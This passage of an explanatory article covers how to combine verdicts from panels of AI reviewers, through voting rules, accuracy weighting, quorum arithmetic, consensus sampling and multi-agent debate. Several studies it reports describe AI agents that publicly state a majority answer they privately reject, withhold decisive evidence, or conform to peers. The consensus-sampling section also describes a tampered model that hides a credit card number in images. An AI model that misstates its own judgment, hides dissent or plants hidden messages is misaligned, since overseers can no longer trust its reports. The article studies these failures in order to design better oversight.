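Most of that difference comes from missing verdicts. In the original data, 9.7% of the verdicts were unusable, often because a reviewer used the wrong format. The majority rule needed eight approvals, so a missing verdict worked like a rejection. After the researchers repaired most of the gaps, the majority's worst error fell to 4.8 points. The veto was largely unaffected, because a missing verdict didn't count as an objection. Anyone setting up a panel should decide in advance what a missing verdict means. The researchers also used the human labels to choose the threshold of four, so 2.8 points is probably a little optimistic.

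The veto was much worse at judging individual comments. It approved 95.5% of the valid comments but caught only 30.9% of the invalid ones, compared with 19.2% for the majority. About 7.5% of all comments were invalid, so out of 1,000 comments the veto would block about 42 valid ones and accept about 52 invalid ones. These errors nearly cancel in the total, so the panel would report 935 valid comments when there were 925, even though nearly two thirds of the comments it blocked would be valid.

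Letting a single reviewer block a comment would have raised the share of invalid comments caught to 74%, but it would also have thrown out about 42% of the valid ones. All 14 reviewers missed the other 26% of invalid comments, so no rule for counting votes could have caught them. If each reviewer had independently caught 20% of the invalid comments, all 14 would have missed only about 4%.

For estimating a share, Jain and colleagues found a better method than voting. If a share g of the outputs is valid, and a reviewer approves a share t of valid outputs and catches a share c of invalid ones, then:

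share approved = g × t + (1 − g) × (1 − c)

Labelled examples give t and c, and the equation can then be solved for g. A reviewer in the running example approves 875 of the 1,000 answers, so g = (0.875 − 0.2) / (0.95 − 0.2) = 0.9, which is the true share. A regression based on this equation, using labelled comments from five models, reduced the worst error to 1.2 points. The regression corrects the total but doesn't identify which comments are wrong.

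### Checking objections before they count

Another way to reduce the harm vetoes can do is to check each objection before it can block anything. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), at the AI company DeepSeek, did this with mathematical proofs in *DeepSeekMath-V2*. They trained a model to grade proofs as 0, 0.5 or 1 and to describe any faults. If rewarded only for matching experts' grades, the model could give a flawed proof the right low grade but invent the fault. The researchers therefore trained a second grader to check whether the reported faults existed and justified the grade. Adding its judgment to the reward raised the average quality of the fault reports, as scored by that second grader, from 0.85 to 0.96. Grading accuracy stayed the same.

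The researchers then used both kinds of check to label new proofs:

1. Run the first grader on the proof several times, separately.
2. For each report of a fault, run several checks on whether the fault is real. The report stands if most of the checks confirm it.
3. Give the proof the lowest reported grade if enough of the reports behind that grade stand.
4. Give the proof full marks if no reported fault stands.
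5. Discard the remaining proofs or send them to human experts.

This procedure rejects a proof with a confirmed fault however many reviewers approve it, but a single unsupported objection isn't enough to reject one. Anthropic's code reviewers use a similar step, in which other agents vote on each reported bug.

In the running example, suppose any confirmed objection blocks an answer, and the check confirms 90% of objections to wrong answers but only 20% of objections to correct ones. Each reviewer's confirmed objections then block 72% of wrong answers and 1% of correct ones. If all the errors are independent, three reviewers let through 2.2 of the 100 wrong answers and reject about 27 of the 900 correct ones. Unanimity without the check let through 0.8 and rejected 128. The check lets through few extra wrong answers here because it confirms most objections to them. If it were prone to the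 same errors as the producer, it would reject some of the most useful objections.

### Weighting reviewers by accuracy

Counting rules give every reviewer equal weight and don't account for how informative each kind of verdict is. In the running example, a reviewer approves 95% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones, so an approval is 4.75 times as likely if the answer is correct. A rejection is 16 times as likely if the answer is wrong (80% versus 5%), so it is much stronger evidence than an approval.

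If the errors are independent, we can multiply these factors. Before any review, the odds that an answer is correct are 9 to 1. After two approvals and one rejection, they are 9 × 4.75 × 4.75 / 16, or about 12.7 to 1. This matches the earlier figure of almost 13, because the answers with exactly two approvals are the ones that a majority rule accepts and a unanimity rule rejects.

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into a weighted vote. For a reviewer that is right with probability p on both correct and wrong outputs, the weight is log(p / (1 − p)). The first section described a panel with one reviewer that was right 90% of the time and two that were right 60% of the time, whose majority was right only 79% of the time. Their weights are 2.20, 0.41 and 0.41, so the two weaker reviewers can never outvote the best one. The weighted vote is therefore right 90% of the time, the same as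 the best reviewer alone.

When reviewers give scores instead of verdicts, people usually average them, which lets one broken reviewer distort the result. If two reviewers give a 4 and a third returns unreadable output that the software records as 0, the average is 2.7 but the median is 4. Acharya and colleagues found that such failures affected up to a third of the smallest model's reviews on one dataset. They recommend the *geometric median*, which is the point with the smallest total distance to the reviewers' sets of scores. It did better than the average when they injected large, biased failures into some reviewers' scores. With ordinary random noise, the average works better. Neither method helps if most of the reviewers are biased in the same direction.

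### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

Accuracy weights normally require outputs with known answers. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate them from the verdicts alone. They had medical records in mind, where several clinicians may record different answers and nobody knows the true one. Applied to a panel, the method works like this:

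1. Guess which outputs are correct, for example by majority vote.
2. Estimate each reviewer's error rates as if the guesses were true.
3. Use those rates to recalculate the probability that each output is correct.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

It may seem surprising that this can work at all. But if errors are independent, accurate reviewers agree with one another more often than inaccurate ones do. Suppose half of the outputs are correct, and reviewer i is right with probability pᵢ on both kinds. If reviewers i and j agree on a share Aᵢⱼ of the outputs, then:

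2Aᵢⱼ − 1 = (2pᵢ − 1) × (2pⱼ − 1)

Three reviewers give three such equations, which is enough to find all three accuracies. Suppose the first and second agree 74% of the time, the first and third 66%, and the second and third 62%. The left-hand sides are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Then (2p₁ − 1)² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64, so the first reviewer is right 90% of the time. The same method shows that the second is right 80% of the time and the third 70%.

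Shared errors can reverse the result. Suppose the first reviewer is still right 90% of the time, but the second and third are copies of one model that is right 70% of the time. The copies always agree with each other, and each agrees with the first reviewer 66% of the time. The same equations now imply that the copies are always right and that the first reviewer is right only 66% of the time. Dawid and Skene's method can reach the same false conclusion while fitting these verdicts perfectly. The weighted vote would then always match the copies' verdict, and the best reviewer would have no effect on it.

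Using this method on a panel of similar models is therefore risky without a labelled sample to check it against. Even a small sample would expose a mistake this large.

### Rules that allow for shared errors

Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, extended the weighted vote to reviewers whose errors are related. The Ising model comes from physics, where it describes how neighbouring magnets tend to line up. Here the magnets are reviewers. Let Jᵢ be 1 if reviewer i approves the output and 0 if not. The log-odds that the output is correct are then:

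b + Σ aᵢJᵢ + Σ bᵢⱼJᵢJⱼ

The first sum is an ordinary weighted vote. The second sum, over pairs of reviewers, adjusts for approvals that occur together. If two reviewers often approve the same wrong outputs, bᵢⱼ can be negative, in which case their joint approval counts for less than two separate approvals. If the reviewers are related in the same way on correct and wrong outputs, the pair terms cancel. The best rule is then a weighted vote, but with different weights from those for independent reviewers.

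In a hypothetical large panel, each reviewer independently approves 70% of correct outputs. About 90% of the reviewers reject most wrong outputs, but a shared misconception leads about 90% to approve the remaining fifth. Each reviewer is still better than chance, rejecting 74% of wrong outputs overall. A weighted vote that assumes independence accepts any output that more than about half the panel approves, so it accepts a fifth of the wrong outputs however many reviewers there are.

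In this panel, though, correct outputs always get about 70% approval. Approval from 90% of the panel therefore suggests an error, and a rule that accounted for the shared misconception would reject those outputs. Balasubramanian and colleagues proved a general version of this result. As the panel grows, the best rule's error rate falls to zero, while the error rate of a rule that assumes independence stays above a fixed level. Real panels are not known to be this extreme. In Kohli's tests, unanimous labels were more accurate than divided ones.

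The researchers also tried the method on six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1. The models judged whether a passage answered a question, whether a comment was toxic, and whether a summary was accurate. The table gives the share of correct decisions.

| Rule | Relevance | Toxicity | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| Weighted vote assuming independence | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.61 |
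| Ising model, same dependence on both kinds of output | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.64 |
| Ising model, different dependence on each kind | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.68 |

These are large gains, especially as Kohli found that even rules fitted with the correct answers recovered little of the accuracy lost to shared errors. It would be useful to test both approaches on the same data. With six reviewers, the full Ising model has 42 numbers to estimate, plus the overall share of positive cases, while the independent version has 12. The researchers used between 1,000 and 3,000 unlabelled items for each task. If two reviewers often approve the same outputs, those outputs may be good, or the reviewers may share a mistake. Without labels, the choice between these explanations depends on the model's assumptions.

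### A test in which voting did not help

Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Consensus is Not Verification*, asked whether any rule based only on models' own answers makes the models more truthful. They used five open models with 4 to 235 billion parameters. Each model answered every question 25 times, with enough randomness for its answers to vary, so pooling all five gave 125 votes per question. The four sets of yes-or-no questions covered factual knowledge (BoolQ), common sense (Com2Sense), expert knowledge (part of Humanity's Last Exam) and events after the models' training. The expert set had 35 questions and the others had 100 each.

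The researchers compared five rules:

- Majority vote.
- The answer given with the highest stated confidence.
- A vote weighted by stated confidence.
- A vote weighted by how popular each model expected the answer to be.
- The *surprisingly popular* answer, meaning the one that received more votes than the models had predicted.

The last rule is meant to find the right answer when only a well-informed minority knows it. Suppose people are asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, and 80% wrongly say yes and expect 95% of people to agree. The other 20% know that the capital is Harrisburg, but expect 80% of people to say yes. The average prediction is that 92% will say yes, but only 80% do. The rule picks "no" because it is surprisingly popular, meaning that it gets more votes than people predicted.

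None of the five rules consistently beat a single answer. The table compares a model's average accuracy on one attempt with the accuracy of a majority vote over its 25 attempts, for two of the question sets.

| Model | Expert questions, one attempt (%) | Expert questions, majority (%) | BoolQ, one attempt (%) | BoolQ, majority (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 27.3 | 28.7 | 61.1 | 61.0 |
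| GPT-oss-20B | 10.1 | 11.7 | 74.0 | 79.9 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 11.7 | 8.7 | 80.1 | 80.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 28.2 | 25.1 | 74.8 | 77.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 21.4 | 20.2 | 69.9 | 69.9 |

Every rule did about as well as guessing on the questions about future events. Stated confidence was a poor guide to accuracy, and the models were better at predicting what other models would say than at identifying the right answer. Raising the temperature setting, which controls randomness, from 0.7 to 1.0 changed the most common answer in only 2.9% of cases.

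The surprisingly popular rule failed because the models rarely included an informed minority that predicted it would be outvoted. The opposite of the rule's recommendation was right 80% of the time on the expert questions but no better than chance on the other sets, so reversing the rule isn't a solution.

The expert results are less general than they look. The models got far fewer than half of the two-answer questions from Humanity's Last Exam right, which is worse than guessing, but Humanity's Last Exam consists of questions selected because leading models answered them wrongly. With only two possible answers, that selection favours questions on which models tend to choose the wrong answer, and these are the worst cases for voting. The other sets are also small. With 100 questions, the 95% confidence interval for a majority's accuracy is about 16 to 20 points wide, so the study could have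 missed a modest gain.

#### Agreement about nothing

The researchers also tested whether the models agreed on questions with no answer. They generated 10,000 strings of 32 random characters, showed each one to the models, and told them to choose A, B, C or D. Neither shared knowledge nor a shared false belief could lead two models to the same letter. Several pairs still agreed more often than chance, with Cohen's kappa as high as 0.35. Kappa corrects for how often each model picks each letter overall, so the agreement means that some pairs were responding to the strings themselves in similar ways.

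Denisov-Blanch and colleagues conclude that the models share biases beyond their shared knowledge. The experiment is good evidence that the models have similar habits, and that the difficulty of real questions can't be the only reason they agree. It doesn't show how many mistakes on real questions those habits cause.

### Why pooling works on some tasks

Pooling had clear benefits in two other studies from 2026. Ron and colleagues cut the average number of failures by about two thirds by having three AI-written programs vote on each output. In the product-description task by Scarinci and colleagues, the majority vote was more accurate than the best of the 21 configurations. The errors in both studies were far from independent.

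In those two tasks, the models were given the information they needed. One model might overlook a condition in the specification or misread a sentence, but voting removes such errors when the other models don't make them. In the study by Denisov-Blanch and colleagues, the models mostly had to rely on what they had learned in training. Voting doesn't remove misconceptions they share from that training, and more votes make the panel look more certain without giving it new information.

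In arithmetic, wrong votes can scatter over many answers, so the right answer can win with well under half the votes. Numerical estimates have a similar advantage because those that are too high can offset those that are too low. Approve-or-reject verdicts have neither advantage.

In the early experiment by Wang and colleagues, a majority vote with no checker raised PaLM's accuracy on school mathematics by 18 points. A checker's ability to filter out wrong answers, which Denisov-Blanch and colleagues offer as a different explanation for the success of voting in mathematics, therefore can't fully explain it. Their data fit the idea of scattered errors better. On AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, the most common wrong answer made up 20% to 63% of a model's wrong answers to the questions where its top answer was wrong. On the easier MATH problems, the share was 65% to 87%, so models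 usually repeated the same wrong answer.

Voting by a review panel is therefore most useful for catching oversights in material the reviewers can inspect, and least useful for confirming claims they all believe from their training. To judge such claims, the panel needs sources more than it needs a better way to count votes.

### Quorums from fault-tolerant computing

Some designers of AI systems borrow their voting rules from distributed computing, where several machines keep copies of the same records and must agree on every change. A *Byzantine* fault is one in which a machine may do anything, including sending different messages to different machines. By a standard result, a system needs at least 3f + 1 machines to tolerate f such faults, with a quorum of 2f + 1. To tolerate one faulty machine, it needs four machines and three matching votes.

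Two requirements lead to these numbers. First, the f faulty members might stay silent, so the other N − f must be able to form a quorum of q members without them, which requires q ≤ N − f. Second, two quorums must never approve conflicting changes. Any two quorums share at least 2q − N members. If 2q − N is greater than f, at least one shared member is working properly and would not have voted for both changes. Setting q to its maximum of N − f turns the second requirement into N − 2f > f, so N must be greater than 3f.

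This arithmetic guarantees that the machines make the same decision, but that decision is valid only because every working machine can check a change correctly. *The Honest Quorum Problem* (He and Yu, 2026) points out that AI reviewers break this assumption. A reviewer can answer on time, follow the voting procedure and still approve something wrong. If three of four reviewers share a misconception, they can form a valid quorum for a wrong output even though none of them is faulty in the usual sense.

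He and Yu therefore add two quantities to the usual limit on faults. Let e be the largest number of properly functioning reviewers that might approve the same wrong output, and let u be the largest number that might fail to approve a correct one. Each limit holds only with a stated probability. The quorum then has to meet three conditions:

- q > f + e, so that a wrong output can't be accepted.
- 2q − N > f, so that conflicting outputs can't both be accepted.
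- q ≤ N − f − u, so that a correct output can be accepted.

In the running example, no reviewer is faulty in the Byzantine sense, so f is 0. Suppose the organisation tolerates a 1% chance that a given wrong answer is approved. With independent errors, all three reviewers approve a wrong answer 0.8% of the time, so e is 2 and a quorum of three is enough. At a correlation of 0.4, all three approve it 6.8% of the time, so e is 3 and the quorum would have to be four. A panel of three therefore can't meet the target under any counting rule.

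Treating the mistaken reviewers as Byzantine faults doesn't solve the problem. The panel would then need at least 3(f + e) + 1 members. If each new member is another copy of the same model, it adds one to the panel and one to e, which raises the required size by three, so adding copies never makes the panel large enough. If there are enough copies to form a quorum, the probability of accepting a wrong output also can't fall below the probability that all the copies share the relevant mistake.

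He and Yu also prove that no rule based only on votes can guarantee that an accepted output is right. The same pattern of votes could come from a panel that has correctly judged a good output or from one that has misjudged a bad output. Telling these cases apart requires other information, such as the result from a reliable checker or measured limits on how often the reviewers are wrong together. Average correlations between pairs aren't enough to set those limits, because two panels can have the same pairwise correlations but very different chances that every reviewer is wrong. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) proposes choosing the quorum from measured correlations, which is better than only counting votes but still doesn't set those limits.

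In *Provenance-Isolated Epistemic Quorums* (2026), He and Yu propose counting separate sources of evidence instead of models. They consider a database whose main server has stopped responding. It may have crashed, or it may be healthy but cut off from the network, in which case promoting a backup would leave two servers accepting changes. Five models that read the same failed health check have only one piece of evidence among them. A hardware monitor and a record of which server is in charge would each count as another source. In an early trial with 40 cases, strict checking blocked every unsafe action but also every useful repair in the 19 cases that needed one. The later design responds to ambiguous evidence by running further read-only tests.

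### Consensus sampling

*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) describes a method that combines the models that generate an output, whereas all the rules so far combine opinions about a finished one. The method is meant for outputs that no reviewer can recognise as dangerous, such as an ordinary-looking picture with a message hidden in it. It requires k models whose probability of producing any given output can be computed. The user assumes that at least s of them are safe, without knowing which ones, and sets a maximum number of rounds, R.

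1. Pick one of the k models at random and have it produce a candidate output.
2. Calculate the probability that each of the k models would have produced exactly that output.
3. Divide the average of the s lowest probabilities by the average of all k, and accept the candidate with that probability.
4. If the candidate is not accepted, start again. After R rounds without an acceptance, abstain.

Suppose two of three models are safe. If all three assign a candidate output probabilities of 0.010, 0.009 and 0.008, the method accepts it with probability 0.0085 / 0.009, or 94%. If one model has been tampered with and assigns its planted output a probability of 0.3, while the other two assign it 0.001, the method accepts that output only about 1% of the time.

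The guarantee follows from steps 1 and 3. The chance of drawing a particular output is the average of all k models' probabilities for it. Multiplying by the acceptance probability replaces that average with the average of the s lowest. A malicious model can't raise the result above the average for the safe models, however strongly it favours its own output. Over R rounds, the total probability of returning something unsafe is at most R times the average risk of the s safest models. This holds for any definition of "unsafe", even one that nobody has written down.

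The method sometimes abstains, returning no output. How often it does so depends on the *overlap* between the safe models, which measures how much probability they give to the same outputs. With three models, two of them safe and overlapping by at least 0.2, the chance of abstaining after R rounds is at most 0.9^R, which is 35% for ten rounds and just under 1% for 44. But allowing 44 rounds also multiplies the limit on risk by 44. The higher limit is acceptable if a safe model produces the dangerous output once in a billion attempts, but useless if it does so once in twenty.

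Kalai and colleagues tried consensus sampling on an image generator with 30 prompts. Two of the three sources were ordinary copies of the generator, and the third hid a made-up credit card number in its pictures. Choosing a source at random would return a tampered picture a third of the time. Consensus sampling returned none in 30 attempts at any setting. It abstained on 37% of the prompts with one round and on none with four. This was an easy test because the two safe sources were the same model, so they overlapped as much as possible. The researchers describe it as a check that the method works as predicted.

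Separately developed language models may overlap very little on long texts, since each phrases things differently, and the method would then abstain almost every time. It is more promising for short, tightly specified answers. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) describes a variant that sometimes returns one of the rejected candidates instead of abstaining.

Consensus sampling protects against a minority of models with a hidden flaw or malicious purpose that the others lack, which is a different danger from most of the errors in this section. When every model has learned the same misconception, they all give the wrong answer a high probability, and the method readily accepts it. In the running example, where each reviewer is wrong about 20% of the bad answers, a comparable limit of 20% times R would be no better than trusting one model.

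## Whether reviewers should discuss before they decide

A vote can't use what only one reviewer knows. Suppose two reviewers read a program and approve it, while a third runs it and sees it crash. Under a majority rule the program passes, although the first two would probably reject it if they saw the crash report. Letting the reviewers talk could correct the decision, but it could also lead the third reviewer to drop a sound objection because the other two disagree.

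Researchers call most versions of this *multi-agent debate*. An agent here is one running copy of a model, and the agents in a debate are often copies of the same model. The common protocols are:

- Open debate. Every agent reads the others' answers and reasons, then answers again. After a few rounds, a vote settles the matter. In a sparse version, each agent sees only some of the others.
- Anonymous revision, as in the Delphi method for human experts. Participants answer privately, see the group's answers without names, and revise privately. Nobody argues with anybody.
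- A chair. One agent reads all the answers and writes a combined one in each round.
- Consensus. The agents keep talking until enough of them agree, with no separate vote.

Each form of discussion takes more work than a vote on the sealed first verdicts, so it has to produce better decisions than that vote to be worthwhile. Beating a single reviewer isn't enough, since voting often does that too. A debate also lets every agent reconsider the question, which might help even if the agents couldn't see each other's answers. A fair test therefore includes a control group of agents that reconsider alone for the same number of rounds.

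### Debate compared with a vote

*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) compared the protocols on seven sets of questions, using five copies of one model each time. The table gives the average accuracy.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B (%) | Llama-3.1-8B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1 | 62.0 |
| Vote on the first answers | 76.9 | 72.4 |
| Open debate, two rounds | 73.8 | 69.3 |
| Open debate, five rounds | 70.5 | 67.6 |
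| Chair, two rounds | 65.5 | 60.9 |

The chair did worse than a single agent, and longer open debates did worse than shorter ones. But most of the gap between voting and debate for Qwen comes from simple arithmetic, where the vote was right 99% of the time and the two-round debate 76%. On the other six sets, the vote averaged 73.2% and the debate 73.4%. With Llama, the vote was still about 2.5 points better on those six.

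Choi and colleagues explain the result with a theorem. They treat each agent's belief as an urn of coloured balls, with one colour for each possible answer. The agent answers by drawing a ball at random, then adds one ball for each answer the group gave. Suppose every agent starts with six balls for the right answer and four for a wrong one, and each sees five answers, including its own. On average, three of those answers are right, so nine of its fifteen balls are then for the right answer. The expected share stays at 60% however many rounds follow. Mathematicians call such a process a *martingale*.

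In this model, agents count answers and learn nothing from the reasons behind them, so the theorem can't show that arguments are useless. The experiments give better evidence, because the average accuracy of individual agents barely changed from round to round. When Choi and colleagues used the answer key to stop agents from abandoning correct answers, five rounds of open debate with Qwen reached 82.9%. Real panels have no answer key, and two practical substitutes, which steered agents towards the majority's answer, averaged at most 76.3%, slightly below the plain vote.

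Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, added a control for the effect of reconsidering without discussion. Five copies of GPT-4o answered 4,900 questions from MMLU-Pro, and their first majority vote was right on 76.22%. On questions where the copies disagreed, the researchers had each copy reconsider under several conditions. The vote's accuracy rose to 77.35% both when the copies reconsidered alone and when they read each other's answers and reasoning, but the discussion used 57% more text. Compared with reconsidering alone, discussion corrected the majority answer on 107 questions and made it wrong on another 107.

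On the disputed questions, individual agents were right 42.2% of the time after reconsidering alone and 45.9% after reading the others' reasoning. But an agent doesn't change the group's decision by joining a majority that is already right. Of the 487 answers that changed only when the agent saw its peers' reasons, 146 went from wrong to right and 166 from right to wrong.

### More agreement on wrong answers

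Discussion can seriously weaken a review panel, even when the majority vote doesn't change, by leading reviewers to make the same errors. In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) ran debates among three copies of the same model, testing three recent open models with 4 to 9 billion parameters. Debate improved on the first vote by about one percentage point for two of the models, and by a smaller amount, possibly due to chance, for the third. But all three agents gave the same wrong answer more often after debate than after solo reflection, by 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points. In longer debates, the three agents' votes were worth little more than one independent vote.

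In the running example with a correlation of 0.4, all three reviewers approve 6.8 of the 100 wrong answers, and exactly two approve another 10.7. If the reviewers talk before deciding and a lone objector gives in half the time, about 12 wrong answers get unanimous approval. The panel also rejects fewer correct answers, about 62 instead of 88, because lone objectors to those give in too. Conformity therefore makes a unanimity rule work more like a majority rule, and an organisation that chose unanimity to keep out wrong answers loses much of that protection.

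Readers can't tell from the written reasons when this has happened. Batra and colleagues made agents that were about to change their answers respond right after reading their peers' responses, before writing any reasoning. With Qwen3.5-9B, 65.4% already gave the new answer, compared with 22.3% of those that changed their answers when reflecting alone. Much of the reasoning that followed seems to have justified a choice the agent had already made.

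### Two studies that compare something else

*Voting or Consensus?* (Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of ending a discussion between AI agents. In tests with Llama 3 8B, voting was better by 13.2 points on reasoning tasks, and consensus was better by 2.8 points on knowledge tasks. These results are often read as showing that voting suits reasoning and consensus suits knowledge. They give little evidence on whether reviewers should discuss before they decide, because the agents that voted had first discussed the question for three rounds.

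Voting's advantage over consensus on reasoning tasks also varied with the test and the model. Voting led by 26.4 points on a set of murder mysteries, 13.1 on a reading test and only 0.2 on a third set. Under the consensus rule, the small model often failed to follow the instructions for the mysteries. The larger Llama 3 70B didn't have this problem, and with it the large advantage disappeared. With the 70B model, discussion rarely beat one agent that reasoned step by step.

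On the third reasoning set, having every agent write its own draft first raised accuracy by 3.3 points. In *Collective Improvement*, a method similar to anonymous Delphi revision, agents draft separately and then see only one another's solutions from the previous turn. This method raised accuracy by 7.4 points over ordinary discussion. More rounds before the vote slightly lowered accuracy.

Kaushal and Singh (2026), in *DeliberationBench*, report that discussion lost by a much wider margin. Five small models each drafted an answer to 270 questions. In the baseline, GPT-4o picked the best of the five drafts. This baseline won 82.5% of the time, while the best discussion protocol, a structured debate between defenders of the drafts, won 13.8%.

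These figures are weak evidence about review panels. The baseline was one strong model's choice of draft, not a vote. Two of the three "deliberation" protocols involved no discussion; the weaker GPT-4o mini only ranked or scored the drafts. GPT-4o also judged the final comparisons, and a model that compares answers side by side tends to repeat its earlier choices. The result does suggest that asking one strong model is better than running an elaborate debate among weaker ones.

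### A model of withheld dissent

Some studies do find large gains from discussion. Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Discussion Gains Less When Dissent Is Withheld*, offer a model of when it can rescue a group whose majority starts out wrong. It covers a choice between two answers, such as approve and reject, and each round works as follows:

1. Each agent has a private belief, which is right or wrong, and sees what the others state publicly.
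2. If most of the statements it sees match its belief, it states its belief.
3. If they don't, then with probability c it states the majority's answer instead. This is the *withholding rate*. Having done so, it comes to believe that answer with probability a, the *internalisation rate*.
4. An agent that states its own belief may reconsider it. The chance of this grows with the share of statements that disagree, up to a maximum of ρ when all of them do. An agent that reconsiders arrives at the right answer with probability r.

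The *net correction rate*, γ, is the rate at which reconsidering moves agents to the right answer minus the rate at which it moves them away:

γ = ρr − ρ(1 − r) = ρ(2r − 1)

If ρ is 1 and r is 0.8, γ is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6.

Now take a large group in which almost everybody is wrong. Each of the few agents with the right answer faces a majority against it. With probability c it stays quiet, and it then loses its belief with probability a, so the expected loss is c × a. With probability 1 − c it speaks up. Its statement leads an average of ρr others to the right answer, but the agent itself switches to the wrong one with probability ρ(1 − r), so the net gain is (1 − c) × γ. The correct minority grows if the gain exceeds the loss:

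(1 − c)γ > ca

Solving for c gives the critical withholding rate:

c* = γ / (γ + a)

With γ = 0.6 and a = 0.5, the threshold c* is 0.6/1.1, or about 0.55. If agents withhold 30% of the time, the gain is 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 and the loss is 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15, so the right answer spreads. If they withhold 70% of the time, the gain is 0.18 and the loss is 0.35, so it dies out. A higher internalisation rate lowers the threshold. At a = 0.9, c* is 0.4, so the right answer can die out even when agents speak up more than half the time.

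Above the threshold, a group can still finish with the right answer if enough of its members start with it, but a small correct minority can't win. The threshold also depends on agents seeing a majority. The model has no threshold if each agent sees only one other, because an agent who sees a correct statement then sees no wrong ones alongside it. Approve-or-reject decisions are the hardest case because all the wrong votes go to the same answer.

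The formula describes a large group, so with three or five reviewers it is more useful for showing what helps or hurts than for setting an exact cut-off.

### Measuring the rates in real models

Mansuri and colleagues tested the model with a *hidden profile*, a task psychologists use to study how groups share information. Five agents formed a hiring panel and had to choose the candidate with more positive findings. A briefing that everyone read listed three findings for the weaker candidate and one for the stronger. Most agents also held two private findings for the stronger candidate and one for the weaker, so they counted four for the weaker candidate and three for the stronger, and chose wrongly. Between zero and three of the agents had enough private findings to choose correctly alone, but the panel always had enough between them.

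The agents first answered alone. In each of three further rounds, they gave a public recommendation and could reveal one private finding. A separate query, which the agent was told nobody else would see, asked for its private answer. The researchers used these records to estimate the three rates:

- Withholding: how often an agent whose previous private answer opposed the visible majority publicly stated the majority's answer.
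- Internalisation: how often, in those cases, the agent's private answer in the same round also matched the majority.
- Net correction: how often agents facing disagreement moved from wrong to right, minus how often they moved from right to wrong.

They ran nine language models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, and used a statistical model that let the rates of withholding and internalisation differ between tasks.

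Agents withheld least when the instructions told them to answer honestly and added that "a lone correct dissent is worth more to this team than agreement." They withheld most when told that the team valued agreement and that contradicting the group had bad consequences. Across the models and instructions, discussion improved accuracy less as the withholding rate rose relative to the threshold.

Models that reason before answering withheld less than the others but still exceeded their thresholds under every instruction. When they publicly joined the majority, their private answers usually moved too (internalisation), which lowered c*. Switching reasoning off, or to its lowest setting, increased the gain from discussion in all six models tested. Withholding didn't change consistently, but internalisation fell or stayed the same and net correction rose.

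Reasoning models also tended to share findings that supported their own choice and withhold those that pointed to the right answer. GPT-4o mini, a much weaker model, shared more of the decisive evidence and gained more from discussion, even though it used shared evidence less well.

This doesn't mean that reviewers should work without reasoning. The hiring task requires little more than counting, and the study's design fixed how many agents started with the right answer. On a hard proof or a complicated program, reviewers without reasoning would probably give worse first verdicts, and better discussion might not make up for that. The result more safely suggests that reviewers who do well alone won't necessarily share the information the panel needs.

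After recording their predictions, the researchers also controlled withholding directly in four models. Forcing every agent to state the visible majority's answer almost eliminated the gain. Forcing agents to publish their private answers helped only GPT-4o mini. The other three models' public and private answers already matched, so asking those models to be honest would correct very little.

"Withholding" is also a loose term, because it includes agents that changed their minds because of new evidence or honest persuasion. In the reasoning models, the evidence visible so far favoured the majority in most of these cases. On two other benchmarks, HiddenBench and MedEInst, the gain again fell as withholding rose relative to the threshold, but there was no clear relationship on MuSiQue. The model underestimates how often groups recover from a wrong majority because it contains only opinions,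 while real groups recovered when private evidence came out. This suggests that revealing evidence does more good than voicing disagreement alone.

### Agents that give in without losing the premise

In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) looked inside models for signs of the gap between public and private answers. They used questions with an unstated middle step. For instance, to name the country where an author was born, a model may first have to identify the city. The model first answered correctly on its own. Three scripted peers then all gave the same wrong country, and the model answered again, with no one mentioning a city.

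The share of agents that gave in was 8% for Qwen3.5-4B, 25% for Gemma-4-E4B, 39% for Qwen3.6-27B and 90% for Llama-3.1-8B. Ni and Zou examined these agents' internal activations at the start of their new answers with a *Jacobian lens*, which estimates the words that an internal state tends to produce. They scored each model by how often the original middle step was among the top 100 words, minus the rate for an unrelated place. A score of 1 would mean that the original always appeared and the unrelated place never did. The scores were 0.85 for Qwen3.5-4B, 0.24 for Gemma, 0.22 for Qwen3.6-27B and a negligible 0.03 for Llama.

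Some agents stated the majority's answer while still representing a premise of their own, which is different from secretly believing the original answer. Artificially strengthening the original premise sometimes restored the original answer in the two Qwen models but had no effect in Gemma or Llama. The peers were scripts repeating one sentence, and the tests covered only facts the model already knew, 3% to 9% of the collection. The Qwen3.5-4B score is based on 54 cases.

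The method also doesn't offer a better way to vote. When copies of each model debated freely, voting on the internal readings was no more accurate in the first round than voting on the stated answers. It was more accurate only in later rounds with Qwen3.6-27B, whose stated answers had become much worse for reasons the researchers couldn't explain.

When Ni and Zou hid the agent's own earlier answer from it, Qwen3.5-4B gave in 89% of the time instead of 8%. The rate also rose for Qwen3.6-27B (to 73%) and Gemma (to 36%), but fell for Llama (to 71%). Showing reviewers their own first verdict during a discussion is therefore a simple precaution, although it won't work for every model.

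### Facts that disappear as agents converge

Discussion can also leave the panel with less information. In *The Deliberative Illusion*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) broke 710 moral dilemmas and 1,044 news stories into short factual statements and marked those that could change someone's judgment. They divided the facts among several agents, gave each agent a starting position, and had them discuss each case for three rounds. A model then checked which facts still appeared in at least one agent's response.

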